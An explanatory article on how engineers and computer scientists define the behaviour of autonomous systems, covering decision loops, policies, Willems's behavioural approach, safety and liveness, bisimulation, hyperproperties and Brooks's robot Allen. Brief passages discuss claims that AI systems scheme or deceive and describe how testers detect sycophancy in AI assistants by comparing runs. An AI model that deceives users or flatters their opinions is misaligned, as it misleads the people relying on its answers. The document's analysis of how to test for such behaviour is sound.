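# Behaviour in autonomous systems: how objectives, information and available actions determine what is observed

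## The parts of a system that decides and acts

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts in its surroundings without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents that run on language models. Engineers use "behaviour" to mean what an observer can see such a system do over time under stated conditions. They explain behaviour by what the designers have set the system to achieve, what information it receives and which actions it can take.

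Everyday speech uses the word differently. People who call a colleague cautious or a machine deceitful mean a trait that persists from one situation to the next. Suppose an engineer watches a driverless car stop at forty out of forty amber lights, on dry city streets in daylight. Saying "the car is cautious" claims much more than the engineer saw, because it also predicts what the car will do in conditions where nobody has observed it, such as in rain, on a motorway, or with a lorry close behind.

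In psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency that shows across many different conditions. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) takes the idea from Gordon Allport, who argued in 1937 that different situations can activate the same tendency but produce acts that look nothing alike. An agreeable person may comfort a friend in one setting and accept a compromise in another. The same act can also serve different functions in different contexts. For both reasons, a single act is weak evidence for a trait, even in people.

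How much traits explain at all is an old dispute. Situationists hold that character matters less for predicting what people do than most of us assume. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) recounts some of the experiments they rely on, in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics attack the experiments, or else revise the idea of a trait so that it responds to situations. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) treats the matter as closer to settled: most of the variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within one person, from one moment to the next, and a trait is a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. The paper writes behaviour as

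Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is the person's stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation X, and ε is noise. The formula has room for both parties to the dispute. It also makes plain why a single observation cannot decide between them, since one value of Y fits a high τ with a weak response to the situation just as well as a low τ with a strong one.

Applying trait words to machines raises a further difficulty, because these words often imply a mental state. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare recent claims that AI systems scheme with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. On their account, deception occurs when one agent attempts to mislead another with untrue information. An observer sees the untrue statement but has to infer the attempt. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic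 by stamping a hoof. His trainer was unknowingly cueing him to respond by exhaling. The crowds saw the stamping accurately but were wrong about the conditions that produced it.

### The decision loop

Engineers and computer scientists describe a system that acts as going round a loop. Two examples are enough to explain it: a thermostat, whose parts are all easy to see, and a driverless car, which is far more complex. Not everyone would include the thermostat. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth count it as an agent, their general word for something that perceives, reasons and acts. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, calls it automated but not autonomous, because it runs a fixed controller for fixed goals and its readings need no interpretation. The explanation below does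 not depend on which view is right.

A system's environment is everything outside it that affects it or that its actions affect. A thermostat's environment is a room and a heater. A self-driving car's includes other vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signals and the road surface. The state of the environment at any moment consists of the details that affect what happens next.

The boundary between a system and its environment is partly a matter of convenience. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, describe a factory delivery vehicle in which one component decides on a steering angle and the steering mechanism turns the wheels to match. They class the deciding component as an agent and the steering mechanism as an object. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the usual convention is stricter and treats anything the agent cannot change at will as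 part of its environment, so a car's own brakes belong to its environment.

A system receives only part of the state, called the observation. A thermostat receives a temperature. A car receives camera images and other sensor data, so a child standing behind a parked van is in the state but not in the observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses separate symbols: wₜ for the hidden state of the world at time t, oₜ for the observation, and zₜ for the system's internal state. It notes that writers often simplify by assuming that all of these are the same. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly uses s for "a state or observation". This simplification is harmless in chess, where the whole board is visible, but for a car on a street it rules out one of the most common explanations of the car's behaviour, which is that the car never received the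 relevant information.

Because a single observation is often not enough, most systems keep some record of earlier ones. The overview writes the updating step as

zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

so that the new internal state depends on the old one, on the action just taken and on what the system has just observed. Where the internal state includes an estimate of the state of the environment, engineers call that estimate a belief. They mean nothing more by it, and in the formal case it is a probability distribution. *Agent Design Space*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, has the example of a robot looking down a corridor. The view does not settle where the robot is, though knowing where it was a second ago helps.

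The action set contains the actions available to the system at a given moment. The thermostat can switch on or off, and the car can steer, accelerate or brake. The policy is the rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does, written aₜ = π(zₜ). A thermostat's policy is short enough to list in full. *Agent Design Space* gives the room three states and the thermostat two, so the policy covers six cases.

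| Room | Thermostat in its "off" state | Thermostat in its "heating" state |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Turn the heater on | Keep it on |
| Comfortable | Keep it off | Keep it on |
| Hot | Keep it off | Turn it off |

In the middle row, the room is comfortable and the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last cold or last hot. The thermostat always follows its rule, but somebody who noted only the temperature and the heater's state at scattered moments could easily conclude that it was erratic, because those observations leave out its recent history.

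A policy specifies "what an agent does in each state, not how it does it," as Agre and Horswill write in *Lifeworld Analysis*. A strip of bimetal and a neural network could therefore have the same policy, and no record of their actions in that room would tell them apart.

After the system acts, the state of the environment changes, only partly because of that action. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates controllable actions, which the agent performs, from uncontrollable ones, which originate in the environment. A car controls its speed and steering but not pedestrians or the weather. The loop then starts again from the new state. A trajectory is a complete record of the observed variables over time, and it always depends on both the system and its environment. The same car with the same policy produces different trajectories on an empty road and at a school gate.

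The last part is the objective, the quantity used to rank outcomes. Engineers write it as a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise. A car's objective usually has several components, and Sifakis distinguishes goals the car must respect continuously, such as avoiding collisions, from goals it can complete, such as reaching the destination. Neither kind has to be represented anywhere in the machine. A thermostat, for example, contains no score for comfort, but its designer wanted a pleasant temperature and built a switching rule to maintain one. Poole and Mackworth therefore describe preferences as "embedded in the thermostat", though they doubt that the thermostat knows them.

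This leaves some freedom in whether to attribute an objective at all, as engineers have long known. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admitted that the phrase was vague. They made it more precise with feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal guides the next movement. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target meets this test, and so does a thermostat, because the gap between the actual and the desired temperature controls its switch. A clock fails because its hands are not moving towards any final condition, even though somebody designed it for a purpose.

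Poole and Mackworth list what an agent's action can depend on at any time: its prior knowledge, the stimuli it receives, its past experiences, its goals or preferences, and its abilities. They add that anything that affects none of these cannot affect the action. Traits such as caution and deceit are not on the list, but they could be part of the agent's preferences or of what its past experiences have left behind. Anyone who explains an action by a trait should therefore give some account of which items on the list make up the trait.

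### Selecting an action and selecting a policy

The verb "select" has two uses in this field that are easy to confuse. A running system selects an action, as when a controller turns the heater on because the temperature has dropped below the lower limit. A design or training process selects the policy, as when an engineer sets that limit, perhaps years earlier. Nils Nilsson's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, in the chapter *Agents That Plan*, describes simple reactive agents, which do little more than look up a response, as having "their actions selected for them". Designers, learning, evolution or some combination of these may do the selecting.

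*Designing Agents*, from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, divides the work behind an agent's actions into three stages. Designers do some of it when they build the agent. The agent does some before it has to act, including learning from data, and the rest between receiving an observation and acting. Their example is a robot that paints car parts in a factory. Nearly all the work happens beforehand. On the line, the robot senses that a part is in position and performs a fixed series of motions. It would not detect that a different sort of part had arrived.

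Suppose a robot paints the wrong part. One correct explanation is that its sensor detected a part and its policy was to paint any part detected. Another is that its engineers never planned for a second kind of part. A supervisor given the first explanation would check the conveyor, while a programmer given the second would change the robot.

Rewards and penalties typically shape a trained system's behaviour during training and need not be present afterwards. A car that learned in simulation, under a heavy penalty for collisions, brakes on a real road because its policy maps the camera image to braking, even though it no longer receives penalties. The explanation that the car brakes because braking avoids a penalty may therefore be true during training but false on the road.

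Present conditions select a system's action through its policy, and past conditions selected that policy. Training may have left a tendency that persists when conditions change. If so, the view that conditions select behaviour and that traits are an unnecessary addition is still correct about where the tendency came from, but it now explains how a machine might acquire a trait and is no longer an alternative to traits.

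### A robot and two corridors

A small example will make it possible to vary one part of the loop at a time. A robot carries parcels from a loading bay to an office, and two corridors connect them. The short corridor takes 2 minutes if it is clear and 10 if something is blocking it, which is the case on 30% of trips. The long corridor always takes 5 minutes. From the loading bay the robot has no way to observe whether the short corridor is clear. Its designers have set it to minimise expected time, which is the average of the possible times weighted by their probabilities:

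Short corridor: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 1.4 + 3.0 = 4.4 minutes

Long corridor: 5 minutes

The robot therefore follows a policy of taking the short corridor on every trip. In the loop's terms, the relevant state is whether that corridor is clear, the robot's belief is a 30% probability that it is blocked, the action set contains the two routes, and the objective is to minimise expected time. Over a hundred trips this policy should take about 440 minutes, against 500 by the long corridor. On about thirty of those trips the robot will arrive five minutes later than it would have by the long one. A clerk waiting on one of those days might well call it reckless, although it made the same choice on all the other trips.

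Summerfield and colleagues distinguish propensity, the tendency to attempt an act, from capability, the ability to perform it. The robot is capable of taking the long corridor, but under these conditions its propensity to do so is zero.

Poole and Mackworth work through a similar case in *One-Off Decisions*, and their result shows how badly trait words can fit a calculation. Their delivery robot may slip and fall down some stairs. The probability of an accident is 0.2 by the short way and 0.01 by the long way, and the robot can also wear pads, which add weight but reduce the damage from a fall. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, the expected values are these:

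| | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| With pads | 83 | 74.55 |
| Without pads | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The robot's best choice is to put on the pads and take the short way. An onlooker would call it careful after seeing only the pads, or rash after seeing only the route. Both choices follow from the same probabilities and preferences, and calling the robot careful or rash adds nothing to a prediction based on them.

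Suppose the parcel robot takes the long corridor one morning. To call it cautious is to attribute a trait to it, and so to predict how it will behave on other mornings and in other buildings. But the choice could have other explanations. The designers may have changed the objective, the robot may have received new information, or the short corridor may have been unavailable. Training may also have left the robot with a tendency to take long corridors whatever the odds, and that explanation is close to calling it cautious.

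The route is the same in all of these cases. A robot that goes the long way because a sensor has detected a spill follows the same path as one that does so because of a wiring fault. Sifakis goes further and concludes that, for autonomous systems in general, behavioural criteria are not enough to establish that an agent is trustworthy, because trustworthiness also depends on how the agent uses what it knows to reach a decision.

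## How control theory and computer science define behaviour

When control theorists and computer scientists define behaviour exactly, they mean the set of all trajectories that a system can produce, including those nobody has observed. A robot that takes the long corridor one morning produces one such trajectory. An observer's records are therefore a sample from the behaviour, and a statement about the behaviour itself concerns which trajectories are possible.

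### A model as a law that excludes outcomes

The control theorist Jan Willems began to develop this view in the 1980s. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, he starts with the set of all outcomes that are conceivable before anyone has modelled the system. A model excludes some of these outcomes, so he calls it "an exclusion law", and he defines the behaviour as the set of outcomes that remain.

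His simplest example is an electrical resistor. The outcomes are pairs (V, I) of the voltage across the resistor and the current through it. Before modelling, any pair of numbers is a candidate. Ohm's law, V = RI, excludes most of them. For a resistor of 5 ohms, 10 volts with 2 amps is in the behaviour, but 10 volts with 3 amps is not. Writing the law as I = V/R changes the equation but not the set of pairs. Adam and Dahleh (2019) therefore hold in *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory* that the intrinsic properties of a system should be properties of its behaviour, not of the equations that describe it.

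For systems that change over time, the outcomes are trajectories, and Willems defines a system as a triple:

Σ = (T, W, B)

T is the time axis. W is the signal space, which contains every combination of values that the variables could take at one moment. B is the behaviour, the set of trajectories that the system's laws allow. Each trajectory assigns a point of W to every moment in T.

A leaking tank shows how the three fit together. Suppose that the tank holds up to 125 litres and loses a tenth of its water every minute, while a tap can add more. The time axis is the minutes 0, 1, 2 and so on. The signal space consists of pairs (h, u), where h is the amount of water in the tank and u is the amount that the tap adds over the next minute, both in litres. B contains every sequence of pairs that satisfies

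hₜ₊₁ = 0.9hₜ + uₜ

A tank loses a tenth of its water each minute and gains whatever the tap adds. If it starts with 100 litres and the tap is shut, this law requires it to hold 90 litres after one minute and 81 after two, which rules out the sequence 100, 95, 90. If the tap adds 10 litres a minute, the tank stays at 100. The law does not determine which of these happens because it does not specify how much water the tap adds. This is typical of any system that is open to its surroundings.

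Willems objects to building the division between inputs and outputs into the definition, although most engineers would call u an input and h an output. Heat supplied to a metal bar raises its temperature, but a hot bar also radiates heat, so it is not obvious which variable drives the other. The physical law only excludes certain combinations of the two. He accepts that inputs and outputs are the natural way to describe devices that process information. The decision loop is a description of this kind, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. His definition is more general and applies to a resistor as well as a driverless car.

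### Connecting two systems

When engineers connect two systems, the variables they share must satisfy the laws of both. Adam and Dahleh therefore define the connected system's behaviour as the intersection of the two systems' behaviours. For example, a 10-volt battery allows any current at 10 volts, and a 5-ohm resistor allows any current as long as the voltage in volts is five times the current in amps. When connected, they allow only 10 volts and 2 amps.

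A controller works in the same way. Suppose somebody fits the tank with a float valve, which opens the tap further as the water falls:

uₜ = 0.4 × (125 − hₜ)

Taken alone, the valve's law relates the flow to the level at each moment and puts no limit on how the level changes from one minute to the next. The tank's law does limit that, but leaves the flow free. Here are three candidate trajectories over successive minutes:

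| Water in the tank (litres) | Flow from the tap (litres per minute) | Tank's law | Valve's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60 | 6, 6, 6 | Allows it | Excludes it |
| 60, 20, 110 | 26, 42, 6 | Excludes it | Allows it |
| 60, 80, 90 | 26, 18, 14 | Allows it | Allows it |

Only the trajectory in the last row is still possible once the valve is connected to the tank. Substituting the valve's law into the tank's gives hₜ₊₁ = 0.5hₜ + 50, so the gap between the water level and 100 litres halves every minute. The valve has ruled out every trajectory in which the level does anything else, which is why an onlooker might say that the tank "wants" to hold 100 litres.

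The valve has added no trajectories. The tank can lose at most a tenth of its water in a minute, since the tap can only put water in, and no choice of valve will change that. Willems proves an exact version of this for linear systems whose laws stay the same over time. Let P be the set of trajectories that the variables of interest can follow before anyone attaches a controller. Let N be the set they can follow while the variables shared with the controller stay at zero. Some linear controller can bring about a behaviour C if and only if

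N ⊆ C ⊆ P

The condition C ⊆ P means that a controlled system can do only what the uncontrolled system could already do. The condition N ⊆ C means that a controller cannot remove trajectories that have no effect on the variables it shares with the system. For example, the float valve cannot exclude anything that happens in a second leaking tank with no pipe to the first.

Willems also uses an everyday device, the spring and damper that close a door, to ask what makes something a controller at all. Let θ be the angle of the door, m₁ the mass of the door and m₂ the mass of the mechanism. Let D be the strength of the damper, K the stiffness of the spring, Fc the force that the mechanism exerts on the door and Fe the force of a person pushing it. Then:

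Door: m₁ d²θ/dt² = Fc + Fe

Mechanism: m₂ d²θ/dt² + D dθ/dt + Kθ = −Fc

Connected: (m₁ + m₂) d²θ/dt² + D dθ/dt + Kθ = Fe

The mechanism controls the door, but it contains no sensor and computes nothing. The two have symmetrical roles as mechanical systems. Willems concludes that the distinction between a controller and the thing it controls makes sense only when we consider how the combination came about. The designer wanted a door that shuts quickly without banging and that people can still push open, and chose m₂, D and K accordingly. As with the thermostat, these goals are the designer's and do not appear in the equation.

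### What the visible variables leave out

Willems calls the variables that a model is meant to describe manifest, and the auxiliary ones latent. For example, the currents inside a circuit are latent to an engineer who cares only about its terminals. In control engineering the internal state is usually latent too, because engineers can generally measure only inputs and outputs directly (Faulwasser, Ou and colleagues, 2022, *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems*). Deleting the latent variables from every trajectory in the full behaviour gives the manifest behaviour.

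That deletion can lose information. *Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) shows this with a small example using abstract sets, which can be adapted to the parcel robot. Suppose the robot takes the short corridor when its battery is full and the long one when its battery is low. Its full behaviour then contains two outcomes, (short, full) and (long, low). Suppose also that a building has chargers that keep every battery full and leaves both corridors open, so it allows (short, full) and (long, full). Somebody who records only routes will find that the robot uses both corridors and that the building permits both. However, the only outcome common to the two full sets is (short, full), so the robot never takes the long corridor in that building.

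If π keeps only the visible variables, M is the system and C is the change in its surroundings, then π(M ∩ C) need not equal π(M) ∩ π(C). A complete list of what a system visibly does in one place may therefore not be enough to predict what it will visibly do in another. Adam and Dahleh attribute the surprise to the observer's choice of what to look at rather than to a property of the system, since it disappears once the observer also records the battery.

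Records do reveal the whole behaviour of one important class of systems. Faulwasser and colleagues describe a 2005 result by Willems and others, known as the fundamental lemma. It concerns linear systems whose laws stay the same over time and which are controllable, meaning that they can pass from any of their trajectories to any other after some delay. If the input varied enough during a single recording of such a system's inputs and outputs, an engineer can reconstruct every input–output trajectory of a given length as a weighted sum of stretches cut from the recording. If the tap stayed shut throughout a recording of the tank, an engineer could learn about the leak from it but not about the effect of the tap.

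Without such a guarantee, many different behaviours fit the same records. In *Distances between finite-horizon linear behaviors*, Padoan and Coulson (2025) discuss one way of choosing among them, the "most powerful unfalsified model". They use "model", "system" and "behavior" interchangeably. This model is, roughly, the one that allows everything in the data and excludes as much else as possible. Calling a car cautious after forty stops at amber lights also excludes behaviour that the records do not rule out, and the fundamental lemma does not support that claim because a car is far from linear.

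### Traces, safety and liveness

Computer scientists call a trajectory a trace. They began using sets of traces to prove things about programs, especially programs that run at the same time and can interfere with each other. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all of its executions belong to the set.

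Their paper formally defines an older distinction between two kinds of property. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, for example that two programs never use the same resource at once. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, for example that every request eventually gets an answer. Formally, if an execution breaks a safety property, it does so by some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. A liveness property has no such point, because any finite part of an execution can be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

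For the parcel robot, "never drives through a spill" is a safety property and "delivers every parcel eventually" is a liveness property. "Delivers every parcel within ten minutes" is also a safety property, because a parcel that misses the deadline cannot later meet it. The difference matters in testing because tests produce finite records, which can prove that a system has broken a safety property but not that it has broken a liveness property. For example, no test can show that an assistant has broken a requirement to eventually correct its own mistakes unless the requirement includes a deadline.

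Many requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, let P be the set of executions in which a robot keeps a parcel upright until it delivers it, and does deliver it. The smallest safety property that contains P, written P̄, requires only that the robot does not tilt the parcel before delivery. The only executions it adds to P are those in which the robot carries the parcel upright forever and never delivers it. Let L be the set of all executions except those. Then L ∩ P̄ = P. L is a liveness property because the robot can always avoid the excluded executions by delivering the parcel. The general proof follows the same steps, with L defined as the set of all executions outside P̄ − P.

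Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different kinds of proof. To prove safety, one usually finds a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one usually finds a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever, such as the number of parcels still waiting.

### Two vending machines with the same traces

Traces can be the same for two systems that a user would not regard as the same. Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Concurrency Theory*, a university lecture course, use a pair of vending machines that has become standard in the field. With a dot for "then" and a plus sign for "or", one cycle of each machine is:

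Late choice: coin.(coffee + tea)

Early choice: coin.coffee + coin.tea

The late-choice machine takes a coin and then offers both drinks. The early-choice machine itself chooses which drink to provide when it takes the coin. In one cycle, either machine can take a coin and give coffee, or take a coin and give tea, so the two have the same traces, or possible sequences of actions. Yet a customer who will accept only tea always gets it from the late-choice machine, while the early-choice machine may take the coin and then offer only coffee. Neither customer nor machine can then proceed, which computer scientists call deadlock. Noll and Thiemann write that equality of traces "does not preserve deadlocks".

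Robin Milner's remedy was a stricter comparison called bisimulation, which pairs states of the two systems. If either state in a pair can move to a new state by some action, the other must be able to take the same action and reach a state paired with that new one. Two systems are equivalent if such a pairing exists that includes their starting states. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) describes this as comparing both the traces and "the stages at which the choices of different possibilities occur".

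Suppose the starting states of the two vending machines form a pair. The early-choice machine can take a coin and move to a state where only coffee is available. The late-choice machine can match this only by taking a coin and moving to the state where both drinks are available. These two new states would then have to form a pair, but they cannot, because tea is possible in only one of them. The machines are therefore not equivalent.

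Bisimulation still compares processes by their behaviour, not their internal construction. In another of Noll and Thiemann's examples, a process that keeps moving to a new state forever is equivalent to a process with a single state, because both can only repeat the same action.

Computer scientists needed the stricter comparison because programs rarely run alone. For example, suppose one program sets x to 1 and then adds 1, while another sets x to 2. When run alone, both leave x at 2. If each runs alongside a third program that sets x to 3, the second program can end with x at 2 or 3. The first can also end with x at 4, if the third program acts between its two steps. As with the robot in the building full of chargers, a difference that can't be seen in isolation can change the result once something else is connected.

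Sets of trajectories can still define behaviour, provided the trajectories record enough. The vending machines' traces coincide because they record only coins and drinks. If they also recorded which buttons work, or every press that produced nothing, the early-choice machine would produce traces that the late-choice machine could not. What counts as the same behaviour depends on what the observer records and can try. But Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for some machines, no single experiment can determine the starting state.

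### Properties that only several runs can reveal

Some requirements apply to a system's traces taken together, so no single trace can satisfy or violate them. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named these requirements hyperproperties in *Hyperproperties*. A trace property is the set of acceptable traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each representing an acceptable system.

Average response time is their simplest example. Suppose a service handles 100 requests, each a separate run, and answers 99 of them in half a second each and one in 20 seconds. The mean is (99 × 0.5 + 20) / 100 = 0.695 seconds, so the service meets a requirement that the mean over all runs stay below one second. It fails a requirement that every run take less than one second. Under the requirement on the mean, whether the 20-second run is acceptable depends on all the other runs. Propensities also describe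 collections of runs. If a car brakes at 95% of amber lights, a single run in which it fails to brake does not contradict that figure.

Computer security provides other examples. Noninterference is a policy that requires the commands of users with access to secrets to make no difference to what other users see. No single run can violate it, because checking whether a command made a difference requires comparing the run with one that omits the command. A related policy, observational determinism, requires that if two runs look alike at the start to a user without clearance, they continue to look alike to that user. A violation of this policy also consists of a pair of runs, and each may be unremarkable when viewed separately.

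Clarkson and Schneider show how to check requirements of this kind. If a violation consists of at most two partial runs, one can treat two copies of the system, running side by side, as a single larger system and check an ordinary safety property of it. The same construction works for any fixed number of copies, but for some requirements no fixed number is enough. For example, a system might split a secret into shares and release one share per run, so that somebody learns the secret only after collecting every share, and there may be any number of shares.

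Clarkson and Schneider wrote about secrecy, but their definition also fits a question that people now ask about AI assistants. Suppose a user gives an assistant an essay, mentions that it seems convincing, and asks whether its argument is valid. The assistant says it is. The argument may really be valid, or the assistant may be following the user's opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The conversation is the same in either case. Adapted to this example, with the user's opinion in place of the secret, observational determinism requires any two runs that differ only in the stated opinion to contain the same verdict. To look for a violation, a tester needs at least one more run, with the same essay and the opposite opinion.

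Language models complicate this, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Two runs with identical prompts can end in different verdicts, so one mismatched pair proves little and the requirement has to be about rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant calls the argument valid in 80 of 100 runs in which the user praises the essay, and in 45 of 100 runs in which the user criticises it. Each conversation might look fine on its own, but the 200 together are strong evidence that the user's opinion affects the answer. The tester must also decide which influences are improper, since an assistant should, for example, recommend a different restaurant after a user says they hate fish.

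Hyperproperties also qualify the account of control as the removal of trajectories. Removing traces from a system preserves any trace property it satisfies, but may not preserve a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs do not depend on secrets. Restricting the system to the third option adds no new traces, but it then reveals the secret every time. Safety hyperproperties, including observational determinism, do survive restriction, because removing traces cannot create a mismatched pair. A requirement on rates may not survive, so an engineer who adds a filter to an assistant has to repeat any earlier comparison of rates.

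### Definitions that engineers use in practice

Working engineers rarely write out sets of trajectories, and their definitions differ on what can have behaviour. SEBoK's *Behavior (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, gives two definitions. One comes from the systems theorist Russell Ackoff, who in 1971 defined a system's behaviour as "a change which leads to events in itself or other systems". In Ackoff's sense, any system whose actions are visible to the systems around it has behaviour, including a car engine. The guide's own, narrower definition covers only the effect of a complex system or organism in use in its operational environment. The entry adds that "cars have behavior (when driven by people), engines have functions". Roboticists also use "a behaviour" to mean a module of a robot's program.

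Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, define the behaviour of an AI agent even more narrowly, as "context-sensitive, goal-directed actions" that unfold over time, adapt to feedback and affect the people and institutions around the agent. A chatbot's answer to one isolated question does not meet this definition, though it may be evidence about the underlying model. Under Willems's definition, the same answer would count as a short trajectory.

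The narrower definitions have the practical advantage of treating a system's surroundings as part of the subject. This matters for safety, which concerns a car in traffic more than an engine on a test bench. A disadvantage is that anyone who adopts the definition of Zhang and colleagues has to establish that an action is goal-directed before calling it behaviour, whereas an engineer using Ackoff's can record the action first and explain it later.

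None of these definitions specifies which behaviour is acceptable. According to *Defining required behaviour*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, showing that a robot or other autonomous system is safe starts with specifying what would count as sufficiently safe behaviour. This involves identifying hazards, working out which of the system's actions could be hazardous, and setting safety requirements.

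For driverless cars, such a specification is incomplete without an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the designers intend the automated driving system to work. The domain may cover types of road, geographical area, speed, weather, time of day and kinds of traffic. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below 50 kilometres per hour, in daylight and without heavy rain. The company's safety claims have the form "if conditions are within the domain, the car does X". Such a claim excludes only trajectories in which the conditions hold and the car fails to do X, so it excludes none in which the car is driving through heavy rain.

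"The car stops at amber lights whenever it can do so safely" is therefore incomplete as an engineering claim. A tester can check the claim "On dry city streets in daylight, the car stops at amber lights whenever it can do so safely", and a regulator can hold the company to it. However, a narrower domain makes such a claim easier to satisfy, and a car with an empty domain would satisfy every claim of this form. Readers of a safety claim therefore need to compare the domain with the places where people will use the car. Conditions may also change during a journey, for example when rain begins, so engineers need a further requirement for what the car does as it leaves its domain, such as slowing down and stopping somewhere safe.

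Most of these definitions do not refer to motive. Alpern and Schneider's "good things" and "bad things" are those that the writer of the specification judges good or bad, and the program need not make any such judgement. Zhang and colleagues are a partial exception because they use the word "goal-directed", but they treat the objectives that developers set as a computational analogue of motivation, without assuming that an agent has psychological needs. Some traits can still be defined without reference to motive. For example, "takes the long corridor whatever the odds" describes a regularity across many conditions, which a restriction on a set of trajectories can express exactly. "Deceitful" cannot be defined this way, because two systems with exactly the same set of trajectories could differ in whether they intend to mislead.

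## Behaviour in robotics: controller, body and surroundings

Roboticists use "behaviour" to mean either what an observer sees a robot do or a part of the robot's program that links sensing to action, such as a routine for following walls. A robot can have several such parts, which an engineer can list. Calling each one a "behaviour module" distinguishes it from the behaviour an observer sees.

The parts an observer sees in a robot's behaviour may not match the parts of its controller, so a robot seen following a wall need not contain a wall-following module. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier's textbook *Understanding Intelligence*, illustrates this with a friend who leaves a cafeteria to go to a class. An observer can divide what the friend does into "avoiding a chair" and "going toward the exit", or into single steps of the left and right legs,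 but can't learn from either division what parts the friend's mind has. A recent proposal by Nyman (2026), in *Behaviora*, still depends on dividing behaviour up. Nyman wants to give each recognisable behaviour, such as reaching for an object, a permanent numerical address, so that robots with different bodies can share it, but admits that where one behaviour ends and the next begins is still an open question.

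### Brooks's layers and the robot Allen

In the mid-1980s, most AI researchers thought that a mobile robot's control system should have three parts, for sensing, planning and execution (Gat, 1998, *On Three-Layer Architectures*). The sensing part turned sonar or camera data into a model of the world. The planner used the model to produce a plan, and the execution part carried it out, so the robot could do nothing until all three parts worked.

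Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, divided a robot's control system by task. Each layer connects sensors to motors and gives the robot one more ability. Engineers finish and debug each layer before adding the next, and never alter it afterwards. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume (take over) the role of a lower one. His first robot of this kind, Allen, was about 43 centimetres wide and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes.

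Allen's lowest layer kept the robot from touching anything. It treated every object the sonar detected as a repelling force that weakened with the square of the distance, and it added these forces together. If the total force was large enough, Allen turned and moved in the direction of that force. A separate module stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives.

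The second layer made Allen wander. It generated a random heading about every ten seconds, and a module named Avoid treated that heading as one more force. In an example with invented numbers, the heading pulls the robot forward with a strength of 1. A wall one metre to its left pushes it right with a strength of 1/1² = 1, and a cabinet two metres to its right pushes it left with a strength of 1/2² = 0.25. The total is 1 forward and 0.75 to the right, so Allen moves off at about 37 degrees to the right of the random heading.

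At this point the two layers may issue different commands. Brooks provided two ways for one module to override another: inhibition, in which a signal blocks a module's output for a set time, and suppression, in which a signal replaces a module's usual input. Avoid's command suppresses the lower layer's command to move away from obstacles, so only Avoid's command reaches the motors. The lower layer receives no signal that its command had no effect. It goes on calculating as before and can still stop the robot. If the higher layer does not produce a command in time, the lower layer's commands take effect again.

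The third layer sent Allen towards distant places. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, one module inhibited the wandering and started a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks had planned to use cameras for this search, but he used sonar because the vision software was unfinished. A path-planning module then stored a goal as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. It sent headings to Avoid in place of the random ones, and checked progress by measuring how far the wheels had turned. Allen detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached the place it had selected. Sometimes a sonar error produced a goal on the far side of a wall. Allen then came to rest near the wall, where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall almost cancelled out, until its idleness triggered a new search.

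### How modules compete for control

A robot that collects drinks cans has to stop collecting while it recharges. Any robot with several modules needs a way to determine which one controls the motors, and Pfeifer and Scheier call this the action selection problem. Brooks's wiring gives the modules fixed priorities in advance. Another method is to add the modules' outputs as vectors, as included in lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016).

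The method used to combine the modules' commands can change what the robot does even if every module stays the same. For example, when a pillar stands straight ahead, one module might command a 30-degree turn to the left and another, with equal weight, a 30-degree turn to the right. If one module has fixed priority, the robot passes the pillar on one side. If the robot adds the two commands, they cancel and it drives straight at the pillar, which neither module commanded.

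Behaviour trees, which Nyman lists among the established methods, arrange conditions and actions in branches that the program checks many times a second. A "sequence" works through its branches in order and stops at the first failure. A "fallback" tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is under way. The parcel robot could run on a fallback with three branches: if the battery is low, go to the charger; if there is a parcel on board, go to the office; otherwise, wait. If the battery ran low on the way to the office, the robot would go to the charger instead, because every check starts with the battery branch.

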